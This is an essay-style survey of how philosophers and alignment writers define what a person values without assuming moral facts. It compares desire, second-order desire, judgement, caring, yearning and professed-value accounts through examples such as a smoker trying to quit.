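# Non-normative accounts of values: defining what someone values without assuming moral facts

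## Two meanings of "value" and what a descriptive definition must achieve

A non-normative account of values is a theory of what it is for someone to value something. It does not assume that the thing, or anything else, is good. The topic belongs partly to value theory, which studies goodness and worth, and partly to metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. It exists because the word "value" has two meanings. It can mean a merit that a thing has, or it can mean something a person cares about, whatever its merits.

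"Honesty is valuable" is a claim about honesty, whereas "Ana values honesty" is a claim about Ana. If honesty really is valuable, but Ana sells fake antiques for a living and has never minded the lying, the first claim is true and the second is false. A person can also value something worthless, as Ana's brother Marco does. He has kept up a worthless feud with his neighbours for twenty years, has given up money and friends for it, and would be sorry to see it end.

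Philosophers distinguish a normative sense of "value", as in "honesty is valuable", from a descriptive sense, as in "Marco values the feud". Harman's *Explaining Value* (1994) addresses only the descriptive sense. He asks why people value what they do, and sets aside theories of what they ought to do unless those theories can also explain what people actually feel and think. Here, a held value is anything that a particular agent values, whether or not it is good. Valuing is the mental state, whatever it turns out to be, that makes something a held value of that agent. Goodness is what is worth valuing or ought to be promoted. It comes in several forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes "pleasure is good" from "it is good that you came", "it is good for him to talk to her" and "that is a good knife", and none of these sentences means that anyone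 values anything.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses "value" in the normative sense. He asks what an artificial agent ought to follow, and considers a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests before turning to values. He defines values, roughly, as "natural or non-natural facts about what is good or bad" and about what ought to be promoted. On this definition Marco's feud is not a value, because no fact makes it good. That result suits Gabriel's purpose, since he is looking for something that a powerful machine could safely serve. But he grants that in practice a machine would have to follow people's beliefs about value rather than value itself. Those beliefs are psychological states, but believing that something is good may not be the same as valuing it. Ana may sincerely believe that honesty is good without valuing it.

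### Moral facts, norms and the objects of mental states

If cruelty is wrong, and not merely disliked, its wrongness is a moral fact. In *Realism, Moral*, Sayre-McCord (2013) describes moral realists as holding that people who make moral judgements purport to report such facts, and that such facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. For a realist, each claim is true if things are as the speaker says they are.

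Anti-realists reject different parts of this picture. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* classifies as noncognitivists those who deny that moral claims purport to report facts. Error theorists accept that moral claims do this but hold that none of them is true. Some writers also define realism more narrowly than Sayre-McCord does. Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, reserves the term "realist" for people who believe in values that do not depend on anyone's mind.

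A definition of values can leave out moral facts without denying that they exist. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) distinguishes realism and anti-realism from skepticism, which is uncertainty about whether moral facts exist. Worley recommends skepticism on practical grounds, because a machine designed to settle conflicts between people's values by finding moral facts would find nothing, or treat arbitrary claims as facts, if there were none, while one designed on the assumption that there are none would miss any that exist. A definition of what someone values can be neutral in the same way, so that a realist can accept it without giving anything up.

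Such a definition might also assume rational norms without saying so. A moral norm is a standard of how one morally ought to act or feel, such as "you should not kill". A rational norm is a standard of how a person's attitudes ought to fit together. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea breaks a rational norm but wrongs nobody. Marco can have perfectly consistent preferences and still break moral norms in pursuing his feud. The two kinds of norm are easy to confuse because "should" is used for both. Steinert gives a non-moral example, telling someone which screwdriver they should use to tighten a screw.

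Not every view cleanly separates rational norms from judgments about what is worth pursuing. For Hume, as Gabriel reports, full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end. Kant and Derek Parfit thought rationality also governs the choice of ends, so a person who spends a lifetime counting blades of grass is irrational, however efficiently they count. Anyone who shares their view will find it hard to assume rational norms while staying neutral about what is worth pursuing.

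An account of held values needs one more idea, that a mental state has an object, which is whatever the state is about. Rain is the object of a fear of rain. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) explains that whoever hopes, believes or desires must hope, believe or desire something. The object need not exist, since people fear storms that never arrive. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, notes that for Franz Brentano, who made the idea popular, one mental state can be the object of another, as when a person has beliefs about her own beliefs. Brentano also thought that every mental state has an object, a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes only to some philosophers. The usual doubtful case is gloom about nothing in particular. An account of held values can leave that dispute open, because valuing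 always has an object.

### Who needs the descriptive sense

Moral realists, like people with doubts about morality, need a notion of value that does not imply goodness. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, says that agreement can no more make an action right than it can make a bomb safe, and that people who think honestly and carefully about what to do may still get it wrong. A realist therefore has to be able to say that Marco values the feud and is mistaken about its worth. This makes sense only if "Marco values the feud" does not already imply that the feud has worth.

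An error theorist thinks that no moral claim is true, but still has to describe what people value. A noncognitivist who explains moral judgement as the expression of an attitude has to explain that attitude without appealing to moral facts. Subjectivists hold, in Steinert's description, that a thing has value because a subject takes some attitude towards it. Although this can seem to erase the distinction between being valued and being valuable, subjectivists need it more than anyone, because if goodness comes from valuing, an account of valuing that mentions goodness is circular.

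Harman describes several ways in which the two senses can bear on each other, none of which could be stated if the word had only one sense. Explaining why something is of value might help explain why people value it. If morality rests on the reactions of an impartial spectator, explaining why people value a thing may amount to explaining why it is of value. Other explanations of why people value a thing undermine the conviction that it is of value. For example, Marco might learn that he keeps up the feud only because his father drilled it into him.

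Social scientists work with the descriptive sense of "value". In *Facts and Values*, the philosopher Charles Stevenson separates descriptive ethics, which studies what various peoples have considered good or obligatory, from normative ethics, and remarks that social scientists do most of the descriptive work. Most psychologists now distinguish value, a quality of an object, from values, the goals and ideals that people consider important. Steinert suggests that "the psychology of values" would therefore be a better name for the field. Milton Rokeach, one of its founders, proposed that everyone has the same 36 values but ranks them differently. A researcher can find that honesty matters more to one person than to another without deciding which of them is right.

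Economists need the notion for a related reason. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, describes a decades-long dispute in economics over whether people can rationally assess "ends", meaning values. Economists who think this is impossible take people's ends as given, while those who disagree want to criticise them. In either case, someone must first establish what the ends are.

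### A candidate definition

The definition under examination runs as follows: a held value is a mental state of an agent, about an experience or a behaviour, that can take a place in a ranking with others. Like ordinary speech, this wording lets "value" cover both the state and what the state is about. Strictly, *x* is a held value of an agent when

1. the agent has a mental state whose object is *x*,
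2. *x* is an experience or a behaviour, and
3. that state can take a place in an order with the agent's other states of the same kind.

Ana and Marco have a sister, Rosa, who does value honesty. On this definition, she has some state about telling the truth, and it ranks above, below or level with her state about sparing people's feelings.

The three conditions do not settle which mental state counts as valuing, and a great deal depends on that choice. Rosa's fear of flying is also a mental state about an experience, and she can rank it against her fear of the dentist, yet she does not value flying.

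The nearest source of the definition is a series of proposals Gordon Worley made from 2018 onwards. Worley wanted to say precisely what it would mean for a machine to share human values, and concluded that nobody could do so without first saying what a value is. *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"* (Worley, 2018) summarises the first attempt, in which Worley criticises an approach from decision theory, then one from axiology, the study of values, and ends with an account in terms of "noemata", the objects of conscious phenomena. Worley also calls these objects "axias" and treats them as what an agent ranks. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), Worley starts again from a looser notion, "stuff people care about", and investigates the structure of values, meaning what sort of thing a value is, rather than which values people have.

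The idea that values have their source in attitudes is much older. The philosopher Wilhelm Windelband, whom Steinert quotes, wrote, "Take away will and feeling and there is no such thing as value". Ralph Barton Perry, in *The Definition of Value* (1914), asked how much of the subjective setting in which we find values belongs to their structure. Both wanted to explain value itself, which is a broader subject than the values people hold. The candidate definition adopts only the idea that valuing relates a mind to an object, and does not try to explain goodness.

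Even the term "mental state" in the definition is contestable. John Dewey, as Hugh McDonald reads him, rejected the Austrian school of value theory's attempt to ground value in the valuer's psychological states. For Dewey, valuing is chiefly something people do, by prizing things and caring for them. The definition follows the Austrians here, so its use of "mental state" will need justification.

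### Five tests

A definition of held values has to include bad values and mistaken ones. Gabriel points out that people sometimes want others to fail in painful ways, and that ignorance or addiction can lead them to want things that harm them. He also takes from Amartya Sen the point that people who have known only deprivation may learn to want very little. A definition that excluded these cases would describe an improved person instead of the actual one. This counts against identifying Marco's values with what he would want if he were rational and well informed. He might drop the feud if he knew more, but he has not dropped it, so this definition could leave out something he now values. Gabriel also observes that a filter of this kind is no longer strictly empirical, though we may still learn something useful from it, such as what would be good for Marco.

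A definition must also distinguish values from beliefs and from passing urges. Steinert reports Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a person who calls something a good medicine but has no desire to take it. Similarly, Ana can believe that honesty is good and give it no weight in anything she does. The requirement is not neutral, because Rokeach defined values as enduring beliefs, and Shalom Schwartz, whose theory psychologists now use widely, also called them beliefs but linked them to emotion and action. Those links tend to support the requirement, because Ana's belief lacks them.

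As for urges, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for models that can tell enduring values from fleeting preferences. *Ecological Values Theory* reports an older claim that values are the standards we use to judge desires, habits and emotional reactions, and so cannot be any of these. But *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley deliberately groups values with tastes and preferences, so a definition based on that work will need an extra condition to keep Rosa's craving for crisps from counting as one of her values.

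People who reason badly have values too. Worley notes that humans may not know all their own values and may not hold them consistently. If having values required consistency, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea would have no values about drinks, which is absurd. A definition may describe the values a flawless reasoner would have, provided it also applies to everyone else.

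The defining clause may not contain "good", "ought" or any other evaluative or normative word. Such words are hard to avoid. Rokeach's definition uses "personally or socially preferable", and one of Schwartz's calls values "desirable trans-situational goals". "Desirable" can mean that people are able to desire a thing or that the thing deserves to be desired, and on the second reading something must be good to count as a person's value. A definition could instead say that the person *regards* the goal as desirable. The evaluative word would then only describe the person's opinion, but the value would become a belief about goodness, and Ana has that belief. Worley's *Values, Valence, and Alignment* has a similar problem when it groups values with whatever else generates answers to the question "what should one do?". A definition whose wording passes this test could still bring norms back when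 somebody applies it to a real person.

Lastly, whoever offers a definition must say what would count as evidence for or against a person having a given value. If a shopkeeper gives Rosa too much change and she hands it back, she may value honesty, dread a scene, or want the shopkeeper's good opinion. Gabriel cites a general form of this problem from the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell: any observed behaviour would perfectly serve a large set of goals. To narrow the set, we have to assume something about how rational the person is, but we can't take that for granted with people who reason badly. If Rosa lies, she may not value honesty, or she may value it and have failed to live up to it. Asking her is of limited help because, on Schwartz's theory, people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions. If valuing is a mental state, evidence for it might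 include what she does when nobody could find out and how she feels after getting away with a lie.

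## Which mental state counts as valuing

The candidate definition requires a mental state but leaves open which one. Steven Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* (2023) describes a smoker who wants to quit, which is a good case for comparing the answers. Because he is addicted, he sometimes feels an urge for a cigarette and smokes one. He notices that the urge stands in the way of quitting and comes to dislike having it. Byrnes calls such an urge "ego-dystonic", a psychologists' term for an inclination that a person would rather not have. An "ego-syntonic" inclination fits how the person likes to see himself.

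Most people would probably say that Luis, the smoker, values giving up and does not value smoking, however much he wants to smoke. A definition of valuing may depart from that judgment only for a good reason.

### Desire

The simplest answer is that to value something is to want it. *Free Agency* (Watson 1975) uses "want" for almost any motive that could help explain an intentional action. In this broad sense, Luis wants both to smoke and to quit, so on this account he values both. If how much he values something also depends on how strongly he wants it, he values smoking more than quitting whenever he lights up, and perhaps less by the time he finishes the cigarette.

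Watson thinks that people equate wanting with valuing far too readily. He cites Ralph Barton Perry, who held that any object of interest has value and that interest includes liking, desire and will. Watson's counterexamples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother places no value on drowning her child, not even a small value that her love for the child outweighs.

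Watson also imagines a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. They may last all his life without his ever seeing anything in their favour, so the example also counts against someone who dismisses the earlier urges as momentary and equates valuing only with lasting desires. Watson contrasts him with a man who chooses celibacy as the more fulfilling life but, unlike the man who blames the devil, thinks that he is giving something up.

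Watson agrees that any desire gives its owner some reason to satisfy it, because frustration hurts. But he points out that this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and tranquillisers or cold showers might do that just as well. If Luis smokes only to stop the craving, a perfectly effective nicotine patch would give him everything he was after.

Watson does not think appetites and values are always opposed. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and many would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced meals. The same can be true of smoking. Watson remarks that nothing could be more incomprehensible to someone who has never craved tobacco than finishing a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. A contented smoker who looks forward to that cigarette may well value it and would be sorry to lose the taste for it, whereas Luis would be relieved to lose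 his.

Watson concedes that people may rarely desire something and see nothing in its favour, since indulging a desire is usually pleasant. But to defeat the simple definition, he needs only the weaker claim that what a person wants most strongly may not be what he values most. The definition counts every urge as a value, including Rosa's craving for crisps, although it has the advantage of containing no normative words.

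### Wanting to want

Luis and the contented smoker both want cigarettes but differ in their attitudes towards wanting them. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) gives Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) as the classic source for theories that start from such attitudes. Frankfurt, as Watson reports him, distinguishes first-order desires, such as the desire to smoke, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a certain desire to be one's will, meaning the desire that actually moves one to act.

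Frankfurt used second-order desires to explain what a person is and what it is to have free will. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, used them to define valuing something as desiring to desire it. This definition was one step in a larger theory of what makes things valuable, and Lewis wanted that theory to connect value with motivation. Michael Smith (1989), in a paper also called *Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes the general strategy of treating the favourable attitude in such theories as a kind of desire, which would explain why people who believe an action is right tend to want to do it.

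On Lewis's definition, Luis does not value smoking, because he does not want to want it. His desire not to want cigarettes is not enough to show that he values giving up, because he could have it without wanting to want anything else. But he probably also wishes his resolve were stronger, in which case he wants to want a life without cigarettes and so values it. The definition agrees with the ordinary judgment about Luis without using any normative words.

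One of Frankfurt's cases is a problem for Lewis's account. A man is curious what it is like to crave heroin, so he wants to have the craving, but he does not want it to lead him to take the drug. He desires to desire heroin, yet he does not value taking it. Frankfurt's notion of a volition handles the case because it requires wanting the desire to be effective, which the man does not. A defender of Lewis could add that requirement, or could discount desires that a person wants to have only out of curiosity.

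Watson raises the more serious difficulty of why a higher-order desire should have more authority than any other. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton, and Watson asks whether a person could be a wanton about the second-order volitions themselves, not caring which of them wins. Suppose that Luis is tired of feeling guilty and wishes he could stop minding his habit. He now has a third-order desire opposing his wish not to want cigarettes. If the higher desire always determines what he values, this one should prevail until he forms a fourth-order desire that opposes it.

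Frankfurt saw this problem and replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of his first-order desires. He says this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson objects that if the commitment is merely a refusal to go on to higher orders, stopping there is arbitrary. If it is more than that, the reply defeats itself, because commitment is then the important notion, and Luis can commit himself directly to not smoking without forming any desire about his desires.

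The objection is more serious for Frankfurt than for Lewis. Frankfurt needed to explain why some desires are more truly a person's own than others. A descriptive definition of valuing only has to pick out the right state, which need not have authority over the rest. But Lewis's definition sometimes seems to pick out the wrong one. Watson describes people whose upbringing leaves them averse to divorce even though they no longer see any justification for staying married. Upbringing can also leave people with desires about their own desires. A woman whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful may still wish that she did not want to dance, years after concluding that there is nothing wrong with it. If she dances every week and looks forward to it, it is hard to believe that she does not value it. Lewis could say that another part of her does want to want to dance. But he would then have to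 compare the strengths of two second-order desires, and the strength of first-order desires was already a poor guide to valuing.

Watson also thinks Frankfurt has the order of explanation backwards. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. Luis thinks about his lungs, concludes that quitting is worth the misery, and therefore wants to resist his craving.

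### Judging something to be worthwhile

Watson ties valuing to judging that something is good or worth pursuing. He identifies a person's values with the ends and principles that the person would, in a cool moment and without self-deception, describe as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values, combined with factual beliefs, produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls them the person's valuational system, and he calls whatever moves the person to act the motivational system. The two overlap but do not coincide in Luis, who judges that he should leave the cigarette alone and then smokes it.

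The reference to a cool moment matters because a craving can affect judgement. With the packet in front of him, Luis may say that one cigarette is worth it, although he would have denied this an hour earlier and will deny it again an hour later. Watson treats such judgements as temporary effects of the desire.

Ana believes that honesty is good but lies without a qualm, so she is an obvious counterexample to the view that valuing something is believing it good. Watson can reply that Ana does not value honesty, because on his view valuing something also involves wanting it in the appropriate circumstances. If an alleged evaluation never inclined someone to act, that would count against its being her evaluation. But Watson also holds that to think a thing good is already to desire it, which commits him to denying that Ana really thinks honesty is good. Many people would find that harder to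 accept than a distinction between believing something good and valuing it.

Samuel Scheffler points out that people also regard many activities as valuable without valuing them. Luis might think choral singing is a fine way to spend an evening, and might even go along if a friend asked him, but have no particular attachment to it. Requiring a link to action does not exclude this case, because Luis has some inclination to sing even though nothing suggests that singing matters to him.

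The definition may also leave out people who do value things. *Gary Watson*, a set of study questions from Oxford University Press, reports a worry that Watson's account of free agency asks too much of children and of people with Alzheimer's disease. The same worry applies to his account of valuing. A four-year-old who will not sleep without a particular toy rabbit seems to value it, but has no conception of a fulfilling life. Watson admits that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with coherent life plans, and settles for long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend. That helps with inarticulate adults, but a four-year-old has no principles to defend. Marco can defend his principles, but may still admit in a cool moment that the feud is petty and has done nobody any good. He would then not value the feud on Watson's definition, although he has given up friends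 for it and would be sorry to see it end.

The definition uses the normative words "good" and "defensible", but only to describe Luis's opinion, so it requires no moral facts. Lewis, who explained value in terms of valuing, rejected this kind of definition because it would have made his explanation circular.

### Caring and clusters of attitudes

Marco's sorrow suggests starting with emotion. On a caring account, people value what they care about, and caring is a lasting pattern of feeling fear when something is threatened, pleasure when it goes well, and grief when it is gone. This definition contains no normative words. The four-year-old has this pattern of feeling towards the rabbit and Marco has it towards the feud, but Ana does not have it towards honesty.

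Luis is a problem for the caring account because his feelings about cigarettes follow much the same pattern. He gets anxious when the packet is nearly empty and is delighted to find a forgotten one in a coat pocket. One could reply that these feelings are only effects of the craving. Luis would accept at once if a doctor offered to remove the craving overnight, whereas Marco would refuse a treatment that made him stop caring about his neighbours. This test distinguishes the two men by asking whether each wants to keep his desire, which is close to asking whether he desires to desire its object. So the caring account seems to need Lewis's account to deal with addiction.

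Other philosophers define valuing as a combination of attitudes. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, describes a view he shares with Valerie Tiberius and others. On this view, a person who values something must have a stable attitude in favour of it for its own sake, such as loving, enjoying or caring about it. She must identify with this attitude, meaning that she is disposed to see it as representing who she is and who she wants to be. The attitude must also shape her emotions and practical thinking, and she must be disposed to treat it as justifying what she does. She may well believe that the thing is good, but she need not believe that it is objectively good.

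Luis's craving is stable, and he may enjoy smoking for its own sake. But he does not think the craving represents who he wants to be or justifies the next cigarette, so he does not value smoking. His wish to give up counts as valuing if it affects how he feels and what he decides, for example if he is ashamed of a lapse and avoids the shop where he buys his cigarettes. If it has no such effects, giving up is only something he thinks ought to matter to him.

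Raibley himself raises an objection to requiring identification. If identifying with an attitude means endorsing it on reflection, or having a higher-order attitude towards it, the theory may neglect ordinary desires and unconscious processes. He is concerned with human welfare, which also depends on these. A definition of valuing may face Watson's question about authority again, since one can ask why Luis's picture of himself should settle what he values. Raibley's wording makes the requirement easier to meet, because someone can be disposed to see an attitude as their own without ever reflecting on it. Rosa can value honesty without having thought about her attitude to it. But if Marco is ashamed of being the kind of man who keeps up a feud, he does not identify with his attachment to it.

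Raibley adds that people do not really value a thing if they are ignorant of its true nature. This condition is reasonable in a theory of welfare, because getting something you value only by mistake may do you no good. A descriptive version of Raibley's account would have to drop it. Otherwise the account would imply that Marco does not value the feud if he keeps it up only because he wrongly believes that the neighbours poisoned his dog.

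Scheffler also treats valuing as a cluster of attitudes and dispositions. In his view, a person who values something believes that it is valuable, is prone to various emotions about it, regards those emotions as merited, and treats considerations about it as reasons for acting. On this account, Luis's anxiety about the empty packet does not show that he values cigarettes, because he does not think they merit it.

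Scheffler uses merit and reasons to get the right result for the smoker, and Raibley uses justification. These notions are normative, but as in Watson's account, they belong to the valuer's own outlook, so neither account requires moral facts. Both do require the valuer to have some grasp of what merits a feeling or justifies an action, and a small child may have none. The definitions in terms of desire, second-order desire and caring use no normative words. Of these, only the second-order desire definition excludes Luis's craving without an added condition, and it gives the wrong result for the woman who likes dancing.

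### Yearning and professed values

A 2025 online dispute was about a similar choice, between a feeling and something more considered. John Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, argues that what people value is quite different from what society tells them is good. He suggests that people can find out what they value by imagining various things and noticing which ones produce yearning, or a feeling he calls "yumminess". His own examples include a great night of dancing, certain dishes at particular restaurants, and a mathematical theory of the internal structure of minds. He takes a stronger feeling to indicate a more important value.

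Wentworth does not claim that the method is infallible. People sometimes discover that they value a thing much less than they had thought. Other feelings can also interfere. When he first imagines the mathematical theory, he feels a slight aversion because he has tried and failed to produce one. The yearning appears only when he sets this aside and pictures the finished theory.

On Wentworth's account, if Luis yearns for a cigarette when he imagines one, smoking is among his values. Wentworth accepts this sort of result, and says that heroin can overwrite a person's values. In his view, people have good reason to avoid that beforehand, but once it has happened they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it. Luis does have a reason to get rid of his craving if he also yearns for a life without cigarettes. But he then has two conflicting values, and his wish to be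 rid of the craving doesn't disqualify smoking as one of them.

One commenter objected that this makes it impossible to distinguish a heroin addict from a gay man in a society that condemns gay sex. Each yearns for something that the people around him condemn, and each may hate himself for it. The commenter argued that the two men differ in what they want to want. Both may say that they do not want to have their desire, but on this view the addict is right about himself and the gay man is mistaken. This would also help Lewis with the woman who likes dancing, since she might be wrong in thinking that she wants to lose her desire to dance. But it requires a way to tell a real second-order desire from a mistaken belief that one has it, which the commenter did not claim to have.

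Byrnes made a different objection, that what Wentworth calls values are closer to what most people call desires. He also thought that Wentworth had overlooked social norms that people adopt as their own. For example, a twelve-year-old girl may be genuinely thrilled by a style of dress because older teenagers and celebrities wear it. Wentworth agreed that she values the style if it produces the feeling by itself, but said that if she really yearns to be liked, she values being liked. His definition therefore depends on identifying what a feeling is about, which may be hard to do by introspection.

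In his earlier essay, Byrnes defined a person's values as whatever they say their values are when asked, with rare exceptions such as deliberate trolling. Luis would say that he cares about his health and means to quit smoking, so these would be his values. Byrnes expects such answers to favour attitudes that people like to see in themselves. When Luis answers, he is thinking more about what he is saying and how others will take it than about the pleasure of the next cigarette or the effort of quitting. This helps to explain why professed values often have little effect on behaviour.

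They must have some effect, though. Byrnes considers a man who says he values being a good friend but is a bad one. He would expect the man to feel bad about it, deny it, avoid thinking about it or find some excuse. If the man did none of these, Byrnes would conclude that he did not value being a good friend and had been lying or confused. The same condition rules out honesty as one of Ana's values, even if she says it is. Byrnes does not claim much for the definition, since he regards the question as mostly an argument about words.

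Another commenter described having a considered and endorsed value of helping sick friends, but feeling no yearning when imagining the errand itself. Buying groceries and leaving them on a friend's doorstep mostly seemed annoying. Helping sick friends is clearly one of this commenter's values under Byrnes's definition, but seems not to be under Wentworth's. The commenter called Wentworth's use of the word fairly non-standard.

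Wentworth's best answer comes from his reply to someone else, where he distinguished roughly "terminal" values, which are wanted for themselves, from roughly "instrumental" ones, which are useful for getting something else. An instrumental value need not produce any feeling of its own, so the errand might be annoying while the thought of the friend recovering, or of the friendship lasting, produces the yearning. This is plausible for many people who run such errands, and it matches how Wentworth treated his own aversion to the mathematical theory. But somebody could feel no yearning at either thought and still go to the shop every time, worry about the friend on the way, and feel ashamed of forgetting.

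Other comments suggest that such cases are common. One commenter cared a great deal about having a room to sleep in but felt almost nothing when thinking about it. Another noticed that a new relationship produces far more yearning than the same relationship ten years later, when it matters much more. People seem to yearn mainly for what they lack or might lose. A third said that fear and disgust are also evidence of values. If Wentworth accepted all these feelings as evidence, his view would become a caring account and would have less trouble with the example of the sick friend.

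Byrnes's method gives the right result for the sick friend, but people must already understand the word "values" to answer the question "What are your values?" Their answers will depend on whether they take it to mean moral principles or whatever they care about. The commenter with the sick friend similarly observed that "What do you value?" and "What are your values?" are very different questions. So a definition based on people's answers relies on a notion of value that it does not explain. It also implies that a child who cannot yet talk has no values, and it would probably miss Marco's feud, which he is unlikely to mention.

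Wentworth's follow-up nine days later, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), defends his view of goodness but does not revise his account of valuing. A critic in the original discussion suggested that one person's values can take several forms, including bodily sensations, feelings of unclear origin, and beliefs stated in words. If so, Wentworth and Byrnes have each described one form of valuing and treated it as the only one.

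### The reply that there are no values

A reader of one of Worley's essays concluded, more radically, that people do not have values at all. In his view, psychologists invented the word as a convenient way to summarise behaviour, and a person's choices, emotions and claims about preferences are what really exist. These can disagree with one another. A man may say he likes sport, choose to lie on the sofa, and feel bad about it. Philosophers call this kind of position eliminativism because it denies that a supposed thing exists.

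Luis fits the description well. He chooses the cigarette, regrets it, and says he wants to give up. An eliminativist can also explain why definitions of valuing keep conflicting. An account based on the strongest desire goes by Luis's choices, a caring account goes by his emotions, and Byrnes's account goes by what Luis says. If nothing lies behind his choices, emotions and claims, there is no further fact about what he values for any of the definitions to get right.

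Worley agreed that people are inconsistent in this way, and gave it as a reason to develop a theory of values that allows for inconsistency. That seems the better response, because a summary can describe something real. Shyness is also a matter of what people do, feel and say about themselves, and nobody concludes that it doesn't exist because shy people sometimes give speeches. Valuing could be a similar disposition to choose, feel and speak in certain ways about a thing. Rosa hands back the extra change, would feel bad if she kept it, and says that honesty matters to her, so she clearly values honesty. The evidence about Luis is mixed, and there may be no definite answer to whether he values smoking.

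The eliminativist also has to explain what claims about preferences are about. The man on the sofa could be wrong when he says that he likes sport, so his claim must be about something other than itself. Perhaps it is about how he generally chooses and feels, and he gets this wrong because he remembers two good afternoons and has forgotten the rest. But then Rosa's claim that she values honesty can also be about how she generally chooses and feels, and her claim is true.

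## Valence as the basis of values

Luis's choices, feelings and statements suggest different conclusions about his values. Several writers suspect that a single, simpler state underlies all three: valence, the positive or negative character that pains, pleasures, emotions and felt desires share. If these writers are right, we could define what someone values by starting with valence and explaining how the brain forms values from it.

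Valence differs from arousal, which is how stirred up the body is. Joy and terror both make the heart race, but joy is positive and terror is negative. Contentment and depression also differ in valence, although arousal is low in both.

### Evidence for a common scale

Carruthers (2018) argued in *Valence and Value* that valence is a natural kind, meaning a category that scientists discover, like gold, rather than one that people make up for convenience, like jewellery. If valence were a made-up category, a burn and a bereavement might have nothing in common except that people don't want them.

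Carruthers points to a single network of brain regions that seems to process all kinds of valence. Paracetamol dulls grief as well as physical pain, and according to a study he cites, it dulls pleasure too. Expecting a pain to be intense also tends to make it feel more intense, and expecting to enjoy something tends to make it more enjoyable.

In one experiment he cites, relief made a pain pleasant. Leknes and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of context*, gave participants moderately painful stimuli in two settings. In the relief setting, a warning signal made participants dread something worse, so moderate pain came as a relief. In the control setting, they had less to dread. Their average feeling about the outcome was −0.8 in the control setting and 2.3 in the relief setting. Their average rating of the sensation itself rose from −1.2, on the painful side of the scale, to 1.1, on the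 pleasant side. Participants whose feelings about the outcome improved most also tended to report the most improvement in the sensation.

This is easier to explain if one mechanism handles both pain and pleasure. But the participants had to place the sensation at a single point on a scale from painful to pleasant, so they could not report that it was both.

The evidence about paracetamol has a similar weakness. *A Social Analgesic* reports an experiment like the one Carruthers cites. Participants took either paracetamol or a placebo and read about other people's good experiences. Those who took paracetamol felt less pleasure themselves, and the drug accounted for about 10% of the variation in participants' ratings of their own pleasure. The experiment found no significant change in how much pleasure participants thought the people in the stories had felt, though it may have missed a small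 one. So the drug seems to dull feeling more than judgment. But a drug can affect two separate mechanisms in the same way, as alcohol impairs both balance and memory.

Carruthers also argues from the role of valence in choice. People deciding what to do imagine the alternatives, respond to each with some feeling, and generally choose the one with the highest overall valence. This would explain how someone can compare things as different as a holiday and a new boiler. He accepts that goals and intentions can guide behaviour when a person feels nothing in particular, but thinks the decisions behind them ultimately come from valence.

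On his view, beliefs about what is good also motivate people through valence. Believing that a wine is good can make it taste better, and believing that an action is good can make the thought of it more attractive. Ana's belief that honesty is good may not have produced any feeling.

Scientists often call valence a "common currency" for choice. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) prefers "common scale", a term he takes from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. Largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, so Carruthers now treats them as two kinds of representation that the brain can compare and trade off. Rolls also avoids "currency" because, as he points out in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, an animal has to keep track of which reward is on offer to act appropriately. If it knew only that something worth seven units was available, it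 would not know whether to chew or to move towards the fire. When Rolls and his colleagues scanned people who were tasting something or feeling warmth on the hand, both rewards activated the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes, within the same range. That would allow the brain to compare taste with warmth without losing track of which is which.

### Three accounts of how valence relates to value

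On Carruthers's account, valence represents value. He compares valence to an impression of number. An infant or an animal can see that there are about thirty dots on a screen without the concept of thirty, and it can tell thirty dots from forty but not from thirty-five. In the same way, a pain can present something as bad, to a greater or lesser degree, to a creature that has no concept of badness.

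This account can use the words "good" and "bad" and still be descriptive. In *On Valence*, Carruthers explains that valence represents adaptive value, roughly what has helped a creature's ancestors to survive and reproduce. Eating when hungry has adaptive value, and tissue damage has the opposite. Other things become attractive or repellent through learning. Carruthers gives the example of someone who vomits after eating chicken salad and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks. If a virus actually caused the vomiting, the disgust misrepresents the chicken. None of this assumes moral facts, since biologists can study what helped our ancestors to survive without deciding whether their survival was good.

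On the hedonic account, valence is an intrinsic quality of experience, so the pleasantness of a hot bath is part of how the bath feels and does not represent anything. Worley describes this account as the view that valence and value are the same thing, but someone could think that valence is a feeling without thinking that values are feelings.

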